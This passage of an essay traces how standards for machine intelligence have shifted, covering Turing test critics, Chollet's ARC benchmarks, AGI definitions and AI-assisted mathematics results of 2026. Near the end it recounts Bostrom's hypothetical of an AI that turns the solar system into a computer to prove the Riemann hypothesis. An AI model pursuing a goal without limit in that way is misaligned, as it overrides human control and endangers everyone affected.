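Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that intelligence is only part of this. Many critics had rejected the test long before 2025. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a talk in 1995 called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful", and Levesque designed his challenge partly because a chatbot contest in Turing's name had given prizes to programs that were clearly not intelligent. Turing died in 1954, so the people who made the claim and the people who reject it are mostly different. The critics'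 main reason is that judges are easy to fool, which they learned from ELIZA and its successors.

Gonçalves asks who, before language models, would have claimed that learning and using language takes no intelligence. The question is fair to anyone who agreed with Turing's opponents that command of language was the hallmark of thinking, and they do not answer it by giving up on five-minute conversations with strangers as a test.

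### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, quotes McCorduck's remark about the chorus of critics and argues that the complaint about moving goalposts confuses the process of intelligence with its product. Nobody is born knowing chess, so people who play it well must have used a general ability to learn, which they could have applied to many other things. A chess program's skill, by contrast, came from the intelligence of its programmers.

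Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. Developers can "buy" any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His full formula averages over many tasks, but its core is a ratio:

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

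Generalization difficulty is roughly how different a task is from anything the system has encountered. Priors are the knowledge it starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. If a person reaches a certain level at a new game after twenty rounds and a program needs a million rounds to reach the same level, the person is far more intelligent by this measure.

Chollet's definition of intelligence takes the proxy argument about Deep Blue further. McDermott had called the program narrow, but Chollet specified what would count as intelligence, before any machine could do it. A drawback of the definition is that it gives no credit for what a system already knows. A retired surgeon who has become slow to learn new skills would score low, though most people would not call her unintelligent.

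To measure this ability, Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with colored grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every area enclosed by a green outline turns yellow. The rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that nobody could train a program on them.

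### Three versions of ARC

The puzzles are easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the secret set scored 97 and 98 percent. Language models alone scored between 0 and about 5 percent until 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, announced a "breakthrough" for OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The model scored about 88 percent using a very large amount of computing.

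ARC Prize had harder puzzles ready by March 2025. Untrained members of the public could solve all of them, but the best entry in that year's contest scored 24 percent. Contest programs must run offline, so entrants cannot use the largest commercial models, which did much better.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, dates from March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The Decoder, a news site, reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

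| Version | Launch | Early results | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0 to 5% for language models alone | About 88%, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24%, best contest entry of 2025 | 91.25%, best contest entry of 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | 70.3% or 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on the setup |

The last row has two figures because of a dispute about how to run the test. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model solved all six levels of one game when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model had previously got past that game's first level.

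This is the problem of competence and performance again. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so it seems unfair to test a model that can't. ARC Prize answers that the standard setup treats all companies' models alike, and that a future AGI ought to manage in it. It now publishes scores from both setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, tested in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in the other.

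ARC Prize also counted actions, as a measure of how much experience a player needs. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and for each level the foundation took the median number of actions among those who finished it. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

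A skeptic can object that this counts only experience inside the game, and that Astra's training on vast amounts of text, which nobody has measured, also belongs in the denominator of Chollet's ratio. A similar objection to AlphaGo was that the brute force had moved from the match to the training. The objection has some merit, but people also bring years of experience with objects, goals and games. The designers tried to address the problem by making games in which specialized knowledge would be of little use.

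There is better evidence that programs can do well at the grid puzzles without much general ability. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored nearly 36 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard after training from scratch. A high score on those puzzles alone would therefore be weak evidence of broad ability.

### What ARC Prize said before and after

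When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove AGI, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. After Astra's result, it called the model "meaningful progress" and said that it was not claiming AGI. ARC Prize had both set the test and judged the result, and it applied the standard it had announced.

If a test's designers say in advance that no score will show that a system is AGI, a high score can't prove them wrong, so they need to say what would. Chollet did so in 2024, when o3 did well on his ARC-AGI test. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This commits him to a standard, but it is difficult to check, because failing to think of such a task does not prove that none exists.

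The next version, ARC-AGI-4, may test that commitment. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027, with tasks that require people to create new ideas. If ordinary people find those tasks easy, the test will measure the same gap as before. If most people fail them, Chollet's condition from 2024 may already be nearly met, and ARC Prize would be holding machines to a standard that most people don't meet. The foundation could have good reasons to study invention, but it should then say that the question has changed.

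### "It only predicts the next word"

Many people discount all these results because a language model only predicts the next word. This is a largely accurate description of the mechanism. The model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the first and longest stage of training, engineers adjust the model's numbers so that it gives higher probability to the words that come next in existing text.

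Language models generate text by predicting probable words, which explains some of their weaknesses. A false sentence can be as probable as a true one, so a model can state falsehoods fluently. The models in the Turing test also needed instructions to sound like an ordinary person.

The description is now incomplete. In later stages of training, engineers reward a model for correct answers or for answers that people prefer, so it no longer learns only to imitate text. It still produces one word at a time, but the probability of each word now reflects which answers earned rewards.

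The larger problem is that the phrase describes the model's output but little of how the model produces it. Kasparov also chose one move at a time, but he still planned ahead. Some next words are hard to predict. To continue the text "73 × 48 =" with 3,504, a model that has never seen this product has to calculate it in some way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the murderer. To predict the name well, a model has to draw some inference from the clues.

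"Only" therefore implies that nothing complicated happens between the text and the prediction, and the mechanism does not support that claim. A bad model may rely on shallow patterns, as the pronoun solvers of 2019 sometimes did, but researchers have to test a model to find out whether it does.

The strongest defense of the argument concerns meaning. In 2020, Emily Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller asked readers to imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and eventually impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller concluded that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone, because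 meaning connects words with something outside language.

A major strength of the argument is that it predicted a failure anyone could observe. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and its answers were useless, but today's chatbots give sensible advice. A defender of the argument can reply that people have written a great deal about bears and sticks, so the model may be repackaging what they understood. That reply is reasonable for bears, and it explains why untested games matter more than familiar questions.

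Nobody had written about the secret games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that Astra took notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and the order of actions to take. In a separate trial with tools, it wrote a program that predicted what would happen next in the game and checked the prediction against the result. A system that does this has working knowledge of the game, whether or not it understands English.

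Language models without long chains of reasoning did very badly on ARC, and high scores came only after companies changed the training and let models reason at length before answering. Defenders who said in 2020 that next-word prediction would not be enough for such puzzles were arguably right about the models of the time. That limit does not necessarily apply to their successors, even though they still produce one word at a time.

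Even perfect performance might not amount to understanding, if the model has no experience of the world and means nothing by its words. This objection, like Jefferson's demand that a machine feel the emotions in the sonnet it writes, is about experience or meaning, and it doesn't predict which tasks the model will fail.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Kocijan's co-authors, has long argued that language models lack reliable common sense. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy adviser who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI could do a list of ten tasks. If it can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

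Some tasks test understanding, such as following the plot of a new film or novel and answering questions about the characters' motives. Others are professional, such as writing legal briefs without invented cases or more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Another is learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. The three hardest are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement.

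The bet was still open in December 2026, with a year to run. Brundage can lose only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the three hardest even if AI manages all the others. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence on the video game task, although its games are much smaller than most commercial ones. AI has also come closer to completing the discovery task. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude. But Alpöge may have had more than the "little or no" involvement that the bet allows.

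Unlike the Winograd proponents, Marcus and Brundage agreed on a list of varied tasks, a pass mark and what the loser would pay. They did not agree on what a result would show about intelligence, so the loser could pay without changing his mind. Their terms also allowed the standard to rise, because whether a novel is "Pulitzer-caliber", unlike whether code has bugs, depends on the reader. By 2027 the judges will have had years to get used to machines that write well.

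## General intelligence and mathematical research, 2023 to 2026

Marcus and Brundage could agree on a bet because neither had to say what the result would prove about intelligence. Anyone who claims that AGI has or has not arrived must take a position on that question, and people mean very different things by "AGI".

### What would count as AGI

George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that during the AI winter of the 1990s, a small community of researchers still wanted to build thinking machines and rallied around the term AGI. Ben Goertzel, one of the pioneers, recalls that people "thought you were a nutcase" for even talking about it. The community expected machines to surpass people eventually, but had a separate name for that stage, artificial superintelligence (ASI).

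Companies later wrote their own definitions. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only matches people, or that needs constant supervision, would not qualify. The standard also depends on the economy, because the tasks that make up "most economically valuable work" change if machines take over some kinds of work and people move into others.

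Hanna and Bender also mention a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft chose another test, whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. This test is precise, but profit depends on the market as much as on the system's ability. A mediocre system might pass if it had no competitors, and a brilliant one would fail if OpenAI gave it away.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale that rates systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of mental tasks they can do. The lowest level of AGI, "emerging", requires a system to do about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, across a wide range of tasks. The next level requires it to match the median skilled adult, and the highest requires it to outperform everyone. The paper rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI.

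*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compared AI models with a well-educated adult in ten areas of ability that psychologists use to describe human intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-5, a model from that year, scored just under 60 percent overall and zero on storing new long-term memories.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford thought AGI had already arrived in 2023, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas argues, much as Sutskever does, that predicting words well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. People with brain damage can lose their language and still play chess or do mathematics, but he sees no such separation in language models and thinks that mastering language gives them an open-ended set of abilities.

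Joscha Bach, another pioneer of AGI, disagrees. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet. It would be more compact than we are and would learn and reason much better, having read far less. Like Chollet, Bach cares about how efficiently a system learns, but no person meets his standard either, because it requires being more compact than a person. A machine that met it would be superintelligent in at least one respect.

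| Source | What would be enough | Verdict on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks without direct training for each | Reached by 2023 |
| *Levels of AGI*, lowest level | About the ability of an unskilled person across many mental tasks | Reached by 2023 |
| *A Definition of AGI* | The abilities of a well-educated adult in ten areas | GPT-5 just under 60 percent in 2025 |
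| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived or be imminent |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement | The ability to generate $100 billion in profit | Depends on sales |
| Bach | Learning and reasoning better than people from less reading | Not reached |

A 2026 comment in *Nature* argued that human-level AI already exists. Readers who agree on what machines can do could still accept that claim by the standards in the first two rows or reject it by the standard in the last.

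Much of the disagreement comes from confusing generality with ability. The first large language models were general but did many things badly, and the pioneers' term referred to generality. Agüera y Arcas thinks that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI, or are asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. Changing the meaning in this way raises the standard for AGI without any new evidence about machines. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, pointed to a specific failure. A model's inability to retain what it learned yesterday is a good reason to say that it does not yet match people, and a later model could overcome it.

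### Claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and said that AGI may have arrived or be imminent. According to Dwayne Monroe's *The AGI Inquisition* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said the release meant we had "entered the age of AGI". Both had a reason to say so, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on. Monroe, a critic of the industry, heard desperation in their enthusiasm. Whether the statement was true depends on which definition of AGI they had in mind, not on their motives or tone.

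Goertzel tried Astra and said that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. This would be a reason to deny that Astra is superintelligent, but not that it is AGI in his own sense. Doing the same work faster is also one of the main ways to outperform people at a job, which is the standard in OpenAI's charter. His other complaint, that the system lacks a creative spark, is more relevant. Within three weeks, mathematicians were describing proofs by another OpenAI model as creative.

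Musser points out that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase the boundary between machines and people, which is the reverse of the AI effect. Their financial interest is enough to explain much of this, but it doesn't make them wrong.

### The view that the term is a cover

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that AGI has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit whoever is trying to build it. They quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". They say the word inspires the awe that "AI" did before overuse in marketing weakened it, and that claims about AGI are "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". Their examples include Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said that AGI would solve climate change and that we shouldn't worry about the emissions of AI systems. They also think promises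 of AGI helped motivate a proposal in Congress to stop US states from regulating AI for ten years.

These examples show that powerful people use the promise of AGI to argue for what they want, but not that the promise is empty. Hanna and Bender's support for that second claim has aged badly. In 2025 they described chatbots as proficient only at predicting words from other words, but the models of 2026 used word prediction to solve problems in dozens of branches of mathematics. Their point that AGI is vaguely defined is much better, and it also applies to skeptics, who can deny that AGI has arrived for as long as nobody makes them define it.

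Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that a vague target looks clear only from far away. The edge of a forest is a sharp line on a map, but someone walking toward it can't say which tree is the first. When every program did one thing, nobody needed to choose between the six standards in the table, because no program came close to meeting any of them. The choice began to matter only when systems met some of the standards and not others. We would therefore expect a dispute over whether AGI has arrived if machines were approaching it, though hype alone could also cause one.

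A US executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" without changing the legal definition, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The new term therefore covers ordinary software, such as image recognition used to sort an agency's mail. This is a label shift because the software did not change, and it is an unusually clear one because a single document ordered it. Earlier label shifts took the name "AI" away from software that worked, whereas this one gives ordinary software the pioneers' term for machines that surpass people. Officials are left without a separate word for such a machine if one appears.

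It is hard to assess whether people have moved the standard for AGI, because few said in advance what would meet it. Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel did, and both have kept to what they said. OpenAI had two definitions at once, one in its charter based on work and one in a contract based on profit, so it could announce or deny AGI by choosing between them. Musser describes only a change in how people in general use the word.

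### What people said AI would not do in mathematics

Mathematics provides a clearer test, because people agree on what counts as solving a problem. Its best-known open questions are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. Only one had been solved before 2026. Many people had also said, in dated statements, when they thought a machine would solve another or what it would mean if one did.

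| Date | Who | What they said | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2006, as recalled in 2026 | Skeptical computer scientists | If AI solves a Millennium problem, that will be the time to panic | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
| March 2026 | Terence Tao | The Riemann hypothesis probably needs new mathematics, and people working with AI will dominate for "a lot longer" | A mathematician and Claude proved it in November 2026 |
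| July 2026 | Forecasters on the website Metaculus | Someone will settle the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s | Four months |
| Early August 2026 | Timothy Gowers | AI can't be better than people at all of mathematics, or there would be a flood of results | Results on 372 problems on October 6, 2026 |
| 2026 | Experienced forecasters | A 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem falls by the end of the year | The Riemann hypothesis, November 20, 2026 |

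The first row comes from *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He writes that even his most skeptical colleagues would have endorsed the test twenty years earlier, and that he now holds the skeptics' position of 2006, updated for what has happened since. He complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do the latest thing, and ask to be woken when it does the next. He proposes imagining the recent news sent back twenty years and asking whether it would have looked like the start of something enormous. He thinks it plainly would have, and that nobody may now retract that answer.

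Aaronson's account is credible because he admits that he was wrong. But he was reconstructing what people used to say, and he names nobody who said it and later abandoned that position. The test was also about when to panic, so someone could have accepted it in 2006 and still thought that a program might solve a Millennium problem without being generally intelligent.

The forecasts in the table, like the early ones about chess, were about timing and are not evidence of a changed standard. They do show how quickly expectations can become out of date. *FrontierMath*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. One week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Metaculus forecast was 2035, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He adds that many forecasters don't update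 their numbers often, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier.

### The results of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a problem posed by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. Resolutions of ten major problems followed in early August.

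In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can develop a point where the equations describing it break down. The proof showed that it can break down, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof ran to 166 pages and took at least about $15 million of computing, by Aaronson's account. It built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University disputes OpenAI's version of how the work came about.

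On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Of the results, 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs. Each result took an average of roughly three hours of ordinary computing time, which they very loosely estimate cost $100 to $1,000. That is less than many mathematicians would spend attending a conference, though the Navier–Stokes proof might look like brute force.

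One of the 372 was the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that, for many optimization problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does is as hard as a famous class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving it for as long as he had known her. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the messages she sent him that night. She called the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations, and said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" through "some alien craziness". She also thought there was a lot to learn from it.

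On November 20 Alpöge announced that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859. He wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people had ever written. Within a day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs.

### Whether AI is mainly good at counterexamples

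By August, people often qualified the results by saying that AI was good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample refutes a general claim, so a machine that tries millions of candidates might succeed without much insight. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Fields medalist Gowers (2026) found some truth in this, noting that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved by then were solved with counterexamples.

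Gowers also showed that the claim is hard to state. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The negation of his theorem is that for every number N, some odd number greater than N is not the sum of three primes. Vinogradov showed that this fails for some N, so in form he found a counterexample to a general claim. Nobody would describe his theorem that way, because the difficulty lay in proving something about every odd number greater than N, not in finding N. For Gowers, whether a result counts as a counterexample depends on which part of the statement the mathematician had to work on. That is a matter of judgment, so someone who wants to belittle a result can apply the label too readily.

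Later counts went against the claim that AI is especially good at finding counterexamples. Leech and colleagues found that 78 of the 372 October results, or 21 percent, were counterexamples. That share is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides for the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results on those problems and about a quarter of the results that people had found over the previous decade.

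The comparison is imperfect because people had ten years and AI had a few months, and the two may have started from different mixes of true and false conjectures. But the claim was that AI could mainly find counterexamples, and the mixes would have to be very different for that to hold. The best-known cases don't support the claim either. The proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis both show that a general statement is true. Only the Navier–Stokes proof resembles a search for a counterexample, since it had to produce one flow that breaks down.

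Gowers's response to the claim is a good example of how to revise a standard. He said what the evidence showed in early August, warned that his assessment would soon be out of date, and asked what the claim's supporters would have to define and explain. He also cited the absence of a flood of results from AI as observable evidence that people were still ahead in some parts of mathematics. The flood came within two months, which removes that evidence. It doesn't prove that AI is better at all of mathematics, because a system could produce a flood by working nonstop on the parts it is very good at.

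### Problems that were "not so important"

Another response was to play down the importance of the solved problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) gathered mathematicians' reactions in the days after October 6. Xiaolei Wu wrote that OpenAI's list contained almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory, while other people were still claiming that the solved problems in their fields were not so important.

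This is a clear example of the AI effect if the same people thought the problems were important before AI solved them. Wu doesn't name these people, so we can't check. But mathematicians had been writing about the problems for years, so we can check whether the field as a whole treated them as important. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Mentions are a crude measure of importance, because some deep problems are unfashionable. Still, the ranking contradicts the claim that AI solved only minor problems.

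Henry Wilton made a related argument. He wrote that open problems have the value mathematicians have given them, as a yardstick for progress and as long-term goals. On this view, solving hundreds of them at once uses up a resource that the community took decades to build. He granted that the problems had mattered and listed more than a dozen that he cared about. He objected to what their loss would do to the people who work on them.

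### Understanding, taste and open-ended work

Many mathematicians now use understanding as the standard. Nicholas Williams wrote in *Proofs and Prompts* that the goal "must always be human understanding", and that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are. This view predates October. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), written in April, opens with a remark by the mathematician William Thurston, who died in 2012, that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

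Yet mathematicians did not run their profession that way. Bessis describes announcing what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk and never writing out a proof. He later realized that by claiming the result he had removed anyone else's incentive to write it up, because credit goes to whoever proves something first. An outsider could fairly conclude from this that mathematicians valued theorems above all.

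The proxy argument explains how both can be true. Until recently, a person who proved a major theorem nearly always understood the proof, so a profession that wanted understanding could reward theorems and get it. There were exceptions, such as the four color theorem, which Tao cited in a March interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. People proved it by having a computer check many cases, and nobody has found an elegant proof. In October, Aaronson reported that people had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. Mathematicians therefore had a good reason to stop treating a proof as a sign that its author understands it.

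STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 that require a video in which an author explains the paper. The program committee said AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Lance Fortnow, in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and test how well the candidate understands them. Both measures test people's understanding and not a machine's, though a machine might do rather well. When Moshkovitz could not find the main claims in the Unique Games paper, she asked Astra, which assembled them from different parts of the text.

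Other people set the standard at judgment about what is worth doing. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that the models' weakness was understanding why anyone is working on a problem. People solve problems as part of a broader program, he said, and models have no such agenda. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, expected mathematicians to put more emphasis on setting research directions and judging the significance of ideas.

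Some of this judgment can already be measured. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested models and 24 experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding program ran the experiments, so coding skill made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, and this efficiency had been doubling about every three months. Anyone who had argued that machines can't choose experiments well would have to concede the point, at least for problems like these, but could still object that Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, not Claude.

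In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with a checkable answer and what it can do on open-ended ones. Lean proofs are among the easiest work to check. Kai Williams similarly suggests that AI may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) accepts that AI is transformative but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

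Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, agrees about where the ability lies but draws the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. So the dispute is partly about how much of the world can be tested. *TasteVal* suggests that more kinds of work can become testable, because it presents a way to score work that people often call a matter of taste, though a wedding is harder to score.

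Yudkowsky also says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign of dangerous AI. The best-known example only partly supports him. In a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into a computer to do so. The AI is dangerous because it pursues its goal without limit, and it would also have been dangerous if given a different problem.

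### What mathematicians are for

In several papers, Roman Sauer had used the trick of replacing a geometric space with a certain object from another branch of mathematics. He found the same trick in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems that he thought could not be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and concluded that mathematicians should "radically expand" their idea of what a mathematician is and does, rather than retreat to whatever they currently regard as human qualities.

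Pagel (2026) notes that machines have been better than people at sums for decades, then asks the question in her title, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* Asking this is quite different from denying that machines are intelligent, though both can sound like moving the goalposts. People who ask it may be trying to work out what their job is now. They can fully admire a machine and still want to know what to teach their students.

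Tao told Patel in March that within a decade AI would be able to do much of what fills mathematicians' papers, "but we will find that that actually wasn't the most important part". His examples were the human computers who compiled tables of logarithms and the nineteenth-century mathematicians who solved equations that software now solves in minutes. In each case people moved on to other problems. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, he said that the field needed to start asking philosophical questions about its goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

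Tao's claim has historical support as a claim about careers, but it is suspect as a claim about what matters. If whatever AI takes over turns out not to have been the important part, no achievement by AI could ever count against the claim. Tao would do better to say now which part is important, as Thurston did.

Tao doubted that current tools could reach AGI and proposed the name "artificial general cleverness". The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* explains that he meant the ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised methods, which may be random, rely on raw computing power or draw on training data. McDermott's reply about Deep Blue, that the workings of any intelligence will look unimpressive once we see them step by step, could also be made to this objection about method. Mathematicians improvise too, and Sauer says it is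 common wisdom that they have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing.

The charge of moving the standard therefore only partly fits mathematics. Hardly anyone had explicitly said that solving a great open problem would prove a machine intelligent, and no named person appears to have said so and then withdrawn it. Aaronson changed his mind in the machines' favor. The shift in the standard from proving theorems to understanding them has a justification, because mathematicians learned that proofs can arrive without anyone understanding them. But that is a reason to judge mathematicians differently. A critic who uses it to deny that a machine is intelligent also has to show that the machine lacks understanding.

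In his March interview, Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure that solving it takes a new type of mathematics or a previously unseen connection between fields. Exhaustive checking of cases would not have met that condition. Alpöge's account suggests that the work went beyond such checking. He says that he steered it toward the right setting, where simple new ideas had already appeared in a toy version, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", proposing steps that he expected to astonish other mathematicians. The proof is still too long and rough for anyone else to judge whether it meets Tao's condition. Tao expects this problem to be manageable, since Lean lets people study each step of a proof in isolation and remove what it doesn't need. If they find new mathematics in the proof, anyone who accepted Tao's reason in March will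 need a different one for calling the result merely clever.

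## Studies of how people's standards change, 2021 to 2026

Mathematicians and chess programmers left dated statements, so anyone can check whether they changed their minds. Most people leave no such record, so researchers have to ask them. Since 2021, psychologists, economists and pollsters have used experiments and repeated surveys to study how people's standards change. Hardly any of them asked whether a task takes intelligence. They asked related questions, such as what is essential to being human or whether an answer is good enough, so the exact wording of each question matters a great deal.

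### What people consider essential to being human

In 2023 Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists who had worked together at Stanford, published five studies of what they called "the AI effect", with 5,111 participants in all. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that participants rated people as more capable than AI on all 20 human traits on the initial list. The gap was small for "shared" traits, such as logic, memory and language, and large for "distinctive" ones, such as personality and morality.

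Santoro and Monin then had half of about 800 people read an article titled "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone rated how essential each trait is to being human, and the people who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits higher. Santoro and Monin ran further studies to rule out other explanations, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, a brief mention of advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

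The classic AI effect would also lower people's ratings of logic and language, the traits machines were acquiring. Santoro and Monin report in their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that this did not happen. Participants gave more weight to the traits machines lacked but no less to the traits machines had, which is not a criterion shift. Moreover, the question was about being human, and someone can think humor is essential to being human while still thinking that logic takes intelligence.

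This result could still make people seem to have dropped a standard. If their ratings of personality and relationships rise while their rating of logic stays the same, logic becomes relatively less important. Someone who would once have named reasoning as the most human trait might now name friendship, even though they rate reasoning as highly as before.

Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT, so most participants had read about capable language models rather than used them. The researchers ask whether people who use such tools every day still react this way. Their classification of traits is also dated, since it lists humor as distinctively human and chatbots now make jokes. If the effect depends on what people think machines can't do, humor should lose its extra importance once people decide that machines are funny. Nobody appears to have tested this.

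### An experiment that found a drop

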